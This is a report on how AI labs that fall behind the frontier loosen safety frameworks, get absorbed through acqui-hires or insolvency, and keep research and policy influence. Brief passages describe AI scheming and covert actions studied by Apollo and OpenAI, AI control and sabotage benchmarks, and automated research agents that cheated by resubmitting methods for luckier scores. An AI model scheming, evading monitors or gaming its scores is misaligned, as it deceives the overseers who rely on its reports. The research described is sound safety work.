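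### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Until 2026, Anthropic described its safety framework as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Many people took this to mean that the company would pause alone if it had to. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on its competitors. Most of these promises concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

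| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can strongly argue that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
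| Anthropic has no significant lead, and at least one such competitor is careless | No specific delay |

A safety-focused lab that stalled among less careful rivals would be in the last row. Anthropic would probably be there too in November 2026, when it led by only a few points. Version 3.0 treats a narrow lead and a long lag much the same if a lab's competitors are careless.

Anthropic's reason is that less careful rivals would take the lead, which is much the same reason Amodei later gave for not slowing down alone. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

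The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a capability threshold, even if it had, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and agrees with TIME that the rewrite dropped the company's flagship safety pledge. Readers discussing Karnofsky's post disagreed over how firm the pledge had been. One cited an earlier statement that developers would delay "if needed", and found it strange to read this as excusing them from delaying whenever other groups did not.

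Williams and Freund began as critics and became more favourable. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that admitting to high risk in a report while carrying on would not have the same effect. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular risk reports, which can cover models it uses only internally.

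Critics' best objection is that a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should push hard for regulation. Anthropic pushed harder later in the year, when Amodei proposed legislation. It had also softened the new policy in April, after readers' comments. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the added statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its specific promises don't cover. This commits Anthropic to very little, though its pauses that summer suggest it will sometimes do more than it has promised.

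### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it made this promise, and it restructured to bring in investors a year later.

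A competitor clause makes it easier for a lagging lab to lower its standards. OpenAI's promise to help the winner would instead remove a lagging lab's reason to race, since the lab would gain little from a dangerous attempt to overtake a rival it expects to help. Rivals would also have a reason to be visibly careful, because that could earn them OpenAI's help.

OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival met the conditions. To stop competing with Anthropic in late 2026, OpenAI's leaders would have had to agree that Anthropic was careful enough and would probably build AGI within two years. They could plausibly dispute either point, and their investors would want them to.

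The promise also applies only if the project in front is careful, so a safety-focused lab that stalled behind reckless rivals would not have to assist any of them. Neither the Charter nor version 3.0 gives a lab in that position a specific reason to slow down.

### Do trailing labs loosen more often?

If falling behind causes labs to loosen their rules, trailing labs should do it more often than leaders. The table lists six changes to published frameworks and the state of the race at the time of each, measured mostly by the ECI.

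| Date | Change | Lab's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens a clause that had covered only an "extreme emergency" | Behind OpenAI's o1-preview |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its protocols depend partly on what others do | Behind OpenAI's o1 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | Took the lead that month with o3 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the range of insiders its security standard must stop | Behind o3 |
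| September 2025 | Google DeepMind deletes its February line but keeps similar reasoning | Behind OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause alone | Ahead of GPT-5.2 on METR's time horizon, but had trailed on the ECI |

Five of these changes loosened a framework, and trailing labs made three of the five. This does not support the claim, because two of the three labs in the race are always behind. If rank made no difference, we would expect trailing labs to make about two-thirds of the changes, or 3.3 out of five. The one change that slightly tightened a framework also came from a trailing lab.

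The May 2025 change suggests that a lab may be most likely to relax a rule just before it has to follow it, whether it is ahead or behind. Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under the corresponding safeguards. Its stated reason for the change was that the threats in question didn't depend on theft by a few insiders.

Competitor clauses may also have spread by imitation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all introduced or broadened them within about six months, with Anthropic first. If the others copied Anthropic, a safety-focused lab spread a loophole in much the way it is supposed to spread good practice. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its reports.

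A better record would cover every framework revision at every lab, along with the lab's rank, how many months it trailed the leader, its cash reserves and how close it was to its next safety threshold. People who didn't know which lab had written each revision would judge whether it was looser or tighter, which can be hard to decide. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic committed to disclosing when it redacts a risk report, but instead of sharing fully unredacted reports with all its regular-clearance staff, it now guarantees them to at least 200 employees.

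Even a complete record might not show statistically whether trailing labs loosen their rules more often than leaders. Suppose trailing labs do so in 30% of half-years and leaders in 15%. A conventional test would need about 120 half-years of data on each group to detect the difference reliably. With only one leader at a time, collecting that much data would take about 60 years.

Internal documents could give an answer sooner by showing when staff first proposed a change, and whether they argued that rivals were pulling ahead or that the rule was impractical. Anthropic will create some of this evidence if it follows its own procedures. Its board and the trust that can choose most of the board must approve the risk report when the company decides to proceed partly because a model would add little to existing risk. The clearest case would be a lab that loosened its rules soon after a rival unexpectedly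 overtook it, and restored them without outside pressure once it was ahead again.

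## Where staff, model weights and research go

A lagging lab that loosens its rules may still fail to catch up. It may then sell itself, lose its staff to a competitor, change its purpose or close. The outcome affects total risk because it determines how much of the lab its rivals absorb. In the earlier rough model, a stall lowers total risk only if *fk* is less than 1, where *f* is the share of the lab's lost resources that rivals take over and *k* is the hazard each unit of resources creates at a rival divided by the hazard it would create at the original lab.

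A larger company can buy the whole lab, or it can carry out an acqui-hire, in which it hires most of the staff and often licenses the technology without buying the company.

| Route | Staff | Model weights | Unpublished methods | Safety promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acqui-hire | Most join one buyer | The lab keeps them, and the buyer often gets a licence | The buyer gets them along with the staff | They stay with a company that has lost most of its people |
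| Acquisition | The buyer employs them, though some leave | The buyer owns them | The buyer owns them | Contracts usually survive, but the buyer can rewrite published policies |
| Change of purpose | Some leave and others retrain | The lab keeps them | The lab keeps the files, and leavers keep what they remember | The lab decides |
| Shutdown | They scatter | Creditors sell them, or the lab deletes them first | They scatter with the staff | They usually lapse |

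A lab has the least control over its unpublished methods. Trade-secret law forbids a departing researcher to copy files, but she will still remember which experiments failed. California, home to most of the leading American labs, also doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, so a rival can hire a lab's key people without making a deal with the lab, as Meta did when it hired a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence.

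### Inflection and the deals that followed

The best-documented deals involve ordinary AI start-ups. They show where engineers and technology go when a small developer gives up competing, and this probably depends little on the developer's mission. But they can't show whether a safety-focused lab's promises would survive a deal.

Inflection came closest to a capability stall. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in March 2022 to build consumer AI, and it trained its own models for a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including Suleyman and Simonyan. Inflection's last model before that did fairly well on benchmarks, but Pi had not gained users as its competitors had, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority heard that the company was finding it hard to keep up with the leading models.

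The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists the other terms. Microsoft received a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, access to computing clusters, and a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It gave Inflection more credit and temporarily lent back some of the former staff to help run Inflection's systems. The CMA blacked out the prices, but American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* puts them at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. It also reports that Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

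Inflection survived under a new chief executive and turned to business customers. By August 2024 it was limiting how many messages Pi's free users could send, to save computing power.

| Deal | Date | Price | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Almost everyone |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not announced | The founders and about 66% of staff |
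| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | A reported $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | A reported $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers |
| Cognition and Windsurf | July 2025 | Not announced | Nearly everyone else, with the product and brand |

In Inflection's deal, *f* was close to 1 because Microsoft got nearly all the staff, as well as the technology and access to chips. If a safety-focused lab ended this way, its stall would lower risk only if the buyer was at most slightly more dangerous than the lab had been. Amazon took about two-thirds of Adept's staff. If the rest had left the field, the deal would have raised risk only if Amazon was more than about 1.5 times as dangerous per person as Adept.

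Head counts can understate what a buyer gains. Google hired less than a quarter of Character.AI's staff, but one of them was Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer and soon became a leader of Google's work on its Gemini models. In the Windsurf deal, Google similarly chose a few people for its own AI lab, according to National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, and took no stake in the company. A buyer could likewise hire a safety-focused lab's best engineers and leave the lab's safety team behind.

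These deals can also happen fast. After OpenAI's attempt to buy Windsurf failed, Google announced its deal on 11 July 2025, and Cognition announced three days later that it was buying the rest of the company. A lab's board might therefore have only days to negotiate protections for the lab's research, while employees are worried about their jobs.

### What competition authorities can do

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired a business, which Microsoft denied on the grounds that individual employees had resigned and accepted job offers, and some had gone elsewhere. Under UK law, a team and its know-how can count as an "enterprise" if they let a business activity continue. The CMA reasoned that AI technology goes out of date so quickly that the people developing it are the core of the business. It also found that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and ways of working,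 which it could not have assembled by hiring people one at a time.

The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024. Microsoft's share of UK chatbot visits, including OpenAI's, was above 25%, but Inflection had added at most five percentage points. Competitors saw Pi as little threat and could easily have copied its features. A stalled lab will often be a weak competitor for similar reasons, so such a review would probably let a stronger rival absorb it. The CMA was also assessing whether customers would lose out, not whether the buyer would handle dangerous models carefully.

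American regulators have complained about acqui-hires but have not yet changed the rules. Companies must normally report deals worth more than $133.9 million before completing them, but job offers combined with a non-exclusive licence may escape this requirement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was looking at the Inflection deal in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Cleared of Antitrust Concerns by UK Watchdog Over Inflection AI Ties*. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said it was examining whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Soon afterwards, US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the FTC and the Department of Justice to act.

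In March the two agencies asked the public whether merger filings should cover acqui-hires and some technology licences. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes deals that leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". The next day, the FTC's top antitrust official said such deals seemed designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). In November the FTC was still reviewing the comments, and National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* advised companies to watch for a proposed rule.

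Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* notes that the agencies can already challenge a harmful deal, even if nobody had to report it. David Wong, in a Yale Law Journal comment that National Law Review discusses, argues that a start-up's skilled staff can count as assets under existing merger law. But the penalties for failing to report a deal are small by the standards of AI companies. In November, two medical-device companies accused of structuring a purchase to avoid reporting it received a record $12 million penalty, which is 0.5% of what Google reportedly paid in the Windsurf deal.

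A lab close to collapse can argue that merging with a leading rival does no harm because it would otherwise disappear. The FTC restated its conditions for this defence in 2026, after a struggling Ohio hospital planned to join the state's largest health system. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) reports that the seller must approach a full set of possible buyers, give them enough time and information, and seriously consider those that raise fewer competition concerns. The hospital found another partner. A failing lab made to run the same search might find a more careful buyer, but regulators would not require it to prefer one, and a lab out of cash may not be able to wait.

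### DeepMind's sale to Google

DeepMind is the best example of a lab that tried to get a buyer to accept safety conditions. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind had not stalled, but its founders, including Suleyman and Shane Legg, wanted far more computing power than a small company could afford. They had worried about the dangers of advanced AI from the start, and Google reportedly promised them that it would create an ethics board to oversee the technology and that nobody would use DeepMind's work for military purposes.

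Google never published the ethics board's membership, so outsiders can't tell whether the board had any influence. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Whatever the original agreement required, it did not keep DeepMind under separate control. Google merged the lab with its other main AI group in 2023, and in 2025 it dropped its AI principles' pledge not to build AI for weapons.

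DeepMind's safety staff fared better after the sale to Google than its ethics board did. Six years later, Legg, his colleagues Laurent Orseau and Jan Leike, and an outside researcher studied how an AI system can manipulate the process by which it learns what people want. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists this among the year's research highlights. Google's money probably let DeepMind do more safety research than it could have paid for alone.

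But the sale of DeepMind also gave Google a lot of knowledge about building capable AI, and Google became one of the three leading developers of late 2026. Whether Google was a less careful owner is debatable, since DeepMind's founders already had to satisfy investors before the sale. DeepMind also had a strong bargaining position because Facebook had been interested in buying it. A stalled lab with only one bidder would probably get weaker promises than DeepMind did.

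### MIRI and Conjecture change course

A lab that doesn't need a buyer can change its purpose. The nonprofit MIRI never trained frontier models, so it had no capability stall, but its main research programme stalled. In 2017 it began looking for a new way to build AI that people could understand and align, without relying on the methods behind modern machine learning. At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had done the work badly. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up on it partly because progress was too slow given how soon they expected AGI.

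Some of MIRI's staff left, some tried to rescue the old research, and others started new experiments. At least two researchers from that period continued in AI safety elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who had spent 2020 comparing proposals for building safe AI, later did alignment research at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris co-founded Redwood Research, which in 2026 helped find the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. These two are prominent, and people who left the field are harder to trace, so their careers don't show what a typical researcher did.

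MIRI's failure probably gave little help to less careful developers, because MIRI had kept most of the work secret by default and had deliberately used methods unlike those of frontier labs. But the secrecy also prevented other safety researchers from examining the failed work and learning from it.

After several years of looking for a new direction, MIRI (2024) made policy and communications its main focus. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier development. MIRI still did some alignment research, but "much less than before", according to a member of its communications team who answered Roko's question on the Effective Altruism Forum. By late 2025 MIRI (2025) was working out in detail how governments could stop the development of superintelligence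 and discussing this with policymakers.

Donors made this change possible. MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, far less than frontier labs spend. Its 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, a little over half of its $6 million target, but further large donations then roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Its donors wanted to prevent a catastrophe and could accept a different way of doing so. Shareholders who had paid for a competitive model would be less willing to accept a lab's switch to writing policy papers.

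Conjecture took investors' money, and its course has been less clear. Connor Leahy and others from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open-weight language models, founded it in London in 2022, bringing capability knowledge into safety work. The company tried several kinds of alignment research and a few commercial products before concentrating on Cognitive Emulation in 2023. Singh's survey of neolabs still associated it with that design in 2026, but Conjecture has never shown that the approach can compete with ordinary language models.

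Several people left Conjecture to do other work on AI risk. Lee Sharkey helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence. There is no public sign that Conjecture's methods helped a frontier lab build stronger models, possibly because Conjecture had little that such a lab would want.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

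A successful lab can also lose its safety staff. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and the company broke up the team, moving the remaining members to other groups.

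Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI had announced the 20% promise on its website, and nobody outside the company had an obvious way to enforce it. If a growing lab will neglect a promise like this, the buyer of a failing lab has even less reason to keep one, because it did not make the promise itself.

Most of the team's best-known members stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to do similar research, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024 but left after about six months and later joined Thinking Machines Lab. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired from the team in April, started an investment fund.

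These moves took knowledge of OpenAI's methods mainly to labs with a stronger stated commitment to safety, perhaps only because such labs existed and were hiring. If Anthropic collapsed, its safety researchers would have fewer such labs to join. Some would join OpenAI or Google, where their work might reduce *k*, the hazard per unit of resources at those companies. Others might go to evaluators or universities, or leave the field. The outcome would depend heavily on whether rivals were willing to hire safety researchers as well as engineers.

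### Who controls the weights in an insolvency

If a lab can't pay its debts, its founders may lose control of its models. In the United States, managers usually stay in charge under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code while they reorganise or sell the company, but a court supervises them. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over and sells the company's assets. In both cases the person in charge must protect the creditors' interests, and the weights are property that could help repay them. A lender that took the weights as security can bid for them using the debt it is owed instead of cash.

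The cloud company that stores a lab's weights doesn't own them, but it may be one of the lab's largest creditors. For Anthropic, that creditor could be a competitor such as Google.

A lab could delete its weights while it is still solvent. Once insolvency is close, directors who destroy a valuable asset risk a lawsuit on the creditors' behalf, and after a bankruptcy filing they would normally need the court's permission to delete the weights. The Supreme Court's 1986 *Midlantic* decision limits a bankruptcy trustee's freedom to abandon hazardous property, such as toxic waste, in violation of laws that protect public health, but it doesn't create a general rule against selling a dangerous AI model.

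Bankruptcy law protects customers' personal data better than it protects the public from dangerous models. If a company has promised customers not to transfer their data, the law restricts the sale of that data, and the court may need to appoint a privacy ombudsman. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a court-appointed ombudsman reviewed the sale, and the winning bidder agreed to honour 23andMe's privacy policy. A lab's promise to keep its weights away from careless developers would not trigger the same procedure.

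The risk from selling a failed lab's weights depends on how far the lab has fallen behind. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly six months in late 2026. If a lab was a year behind when it failed, anyone could already download a better model, so selling its weights would add little risk unless the model had unusual dangerous skills or the sale included a version with its safeguards removed for testing. The risk would be much more serious if a lab ran out of money while still at the frontier, because its weights would be more dangerous and more valuable to a buyer.

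### What could bind a buyer

A lab's published safety framework usually doesn't bind anyone who buys its weights. A bankruptcy court also wouldn't have to follow the wishes of Anthropic's trust about who should get the models. Being a public benefit corporation adds little protection, because members of the public generally can't sue to enforce the company's stated purpose, and a buyer with an ordinary corporate structure wouldn't take on that purpose by purchasing the assets.

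A lab could get stronger protection from a contract in which the buyer promises to keep certain safeguards and an independent nonprofit has the right to sue to enforce that promise. The lab would need to negotiate this before it was desperate. Even then, a bankrupt company can often reject ongoing contracts, leaving the other party with a claim for damages that may recover only a fraction of its value. Courts can also sell assets free of many earlier claims.

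Legislation would cover more buyers, but it has gaps too. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so it might not cover a company that only bought finished weights and ran them. The US government can review foreign purchases on national-security grounds, but these reviews wouldn't stop a careless American buyer. None of these measures would cover what the staff know, which is most of what a buyer gets in an acqui-hire.

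The most reliable protection might be to keep the lab from owning the weights. A separate nonprofit with no large debts could own them and license them to the lab on condition that it kept the safeguards. If the lab failed, the nonprofit could refuse to license them to a careless buyer, or delete them. This arrangement would have to be in place long before the lab was in trouble, because a court can reverse a transfer made shortly before bankruptcy. It would also make borrowing more expensive for the lab, since lenders could no longer count on selling its most valuable asset.

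## Whether alignment research and policy influence survive without a frontier model

A lab that falls behind the frontier can keep operating for years if it stays solvent. It can then reduce the risk other developers create mainly by publishing research and persuading governments to adopt rules. Anthropic justified building frontier models largely by arguing that some safety research requires them, so the harm from a stall depends partly on how much safety research can't be done on weaker models.

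### The access researchers need

| Access | What researchers can do with it | What a lagging lab would lack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prove theorems, design training schemes, write safety cases | Almost nothing |
| Paid access to rivals' models | Measure capabilities, look for deception, test monitoring, use the models as research assistants | Unreleased models and anything else the seller withholds |
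| Open-weight models | Retrain them and edit their internals | The newest capabilities, by roughly six months |
| A frontier model's weights and training process | Study how dangerous behaviour arises in the most capable models and change how they learn | Nearly all of this, unless a rival helps |

Bengio's team at LawZero did not need a frontier model to make its mathematical safety case, but testing whether a Scientist AI predicts well will require a large model.

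Researchers can do a lot of useful measurement with only a paid account for an AI model. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without. That result applies only to the tools of early 2025, but METR could repeat the trial with any model on sale.

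Redwood Research had no frontier model of its own when it developed much of "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to do harm. Its first control experiments, in 2023, used GPT-4 as the untrustworthy model and the weaker GPT-3.5 to help check GPT-4's code. In 2026, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and four colleagues published a benchmark for finding and fixing deliberate sabotage in machine-learning code.

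Other work needs a developer's cooperation. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Apollo helped design tests for covert actions such as withholding information, and OpenAI trained a version of its o3 model to avoid such actions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, though the model also became more aware that it was being tested, which may explain part of the drop. Apollo could have run many of the tests alone, but it needed OpenAI to train the model.

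A lagging lab might find it harder than a nonprofit to get this kind of help, because it is still a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's released models for misalignment in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed, but each had a frontier model to offer in return.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

An August 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley shows how much alignment research a lab could do with rented models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules).

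For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results, but could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

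Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged over three to five benchmarks. They used a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 50%, and one that made no progress on just one benchmark would score zero.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

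Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure benefited from luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the humans 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score.

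A lagging lab could have done nearly all of this. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of monitoring and GPUs.

One experiment did need Anthropic's unreleased weights. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

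Anthropic describes the winning solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the production procedure has to do much more than reduce ten measured failures, and the agent had optimised for the same auditing tool that produced its score. Sonnet 5 was also only two points behind the early Opus model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap of less than two months at the recent pace. The result doesn't show that a lab a year behind could use its own models to align a rival's.

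Falling behind would most damage a lab's ability to find new problems. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works for days. A lagging lab would encounter these failures late, or learn of them only when a rival disclosed them.

Chen and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to research whose success is hard to judge. Automation has gone a little beyond fixing measured failures. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on overseeing models and detecting scheming. If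 that is right, a lagging lab's research output will depend more and more on whether its rivals sell it their best models.

### Do rivals use the research?

Some advocates of regulation argue that less careful labs will ignore even convincing safety research. A careful lab adopts each new safeguard, which uses computing power and slows the lab down. A reckless lab skips the safeguard because its investors see it as a waste of money. The reckless lab then pulls ahead, attracts more investment and gets more research help from its better models. On this argument, good safety research without regulation could leave a more reckless lab in the lead than if nobody had done the research.

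AI labs have used safety research published by their competitors. When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it used Anthropic's published data on harmful answers to help train the model that judged the safety of their responses. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both took up sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding recognisable concepts inside a model, after Anthropic and others published work on them in 2023. Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority in 2025 because it had done poorly on practical tasks, which was a reasonable response to the evidence, whatever the commercial incentives.

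xAI's adoption of a benchmark called MASK fits the argument better. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI developed MASK to measure how often a model says things it believes to be false. xAI put it into its 2025 risk framework, but required only that its models be dishonest less than half the time. A lab can adopt a measurement from outside and still set a standard so low that the measurement changes nothing.

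All these cases involved cheap research or research that helped the product, so they are weak evidence of whether a rival would accept a long delay because of someone else's findings. Rivals may also have used research without saying so, or cited it without changing their models.

Automation could make adoption easier still. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on a technique that Google researchers had published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly in a form invented at Stanford, which has no frontier model. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They made that comparison only once, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lagging lab's papers could reach rivals through the rivals' own agents, regardless of how good the lab's models are. The rivals would still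 have to decide to devote computing power to the fixes.

### Who is heard in Washington

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, but according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that help set the voluntary standards may therefore influence later laws.

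Companies did not need one of the best models to sign the accord. Meta had been about six months behind in August, xAI was also behind, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose leaders attended but did not sign.

Meta seems to have started the process that led to the industry's AI pact. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with the Speaker of the House, who sat beside him at a state dinner. Zuckerberg later sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped recruit them. The account comes from Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source. If this account is right, a company that lags in AI can still have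 great influence, at least if it is as rich and well connected as Meta, which a stalled safety-focused lab probably wouldn't be.

A lab without a frontier model might also have less contact with government reviewers. In August the White House and leading companies agreed on a voluntary system that lets officials examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The system reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks, which would exclude most of what a lagging lab builds. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the system, and that the administration did not plan to publish the rules.

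People outside the AI companies have some access to policymakers. Trump has told his new Super Intelligence Force to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that at its first official meeting, in October, the task force commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules.

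### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone further than the accord. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audits begin in 2028. Fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

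Neither threshold depends on how a developer's models rank against its competitors'. A lab that had fallen behind would still need an audit if it had enough customers, and a lab with no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, would not need one even if it had the most capable model in the world.

Two frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, testified for the bill, according to Capitol News Illinois, and Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support it. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reports that when an industry lobbyist objected that no US company had the credentials to audit frontier models, Representative Daniel Didech answered that the AI companies' support showed they could work under the proposal. A university professor can't give legislators that kind of reassurance. A lagging lab could say it could afford the audits,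 but opponents could blame such costs for its being behind.

Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted. It also backed a stricter House bill with protections for children who use chatbots, but one of the bill's Senate supporters switched to SB 315. Capitol News Illinois describes SB 315 as the product of negotiations among key stakeholders. The nonprofit Secure AI Project also testified, so the labs were not the only ones arguing for regulation.

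The law could give groups without frontier models more influence as auditors. Auditors need experience with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. Organisations like METR have the expertise, though Latham & Watkins doubt that every safety research group has enough audit experience or independence. A stalled lab could also try to become an auditor, but it couldn't audit a rival that owned its shares.

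A law like SB 315 is also the most durable influence a careful lab can have, because it would still bind OpenAI and Google if Anthropic fell two years behind.

### Influence without a lab

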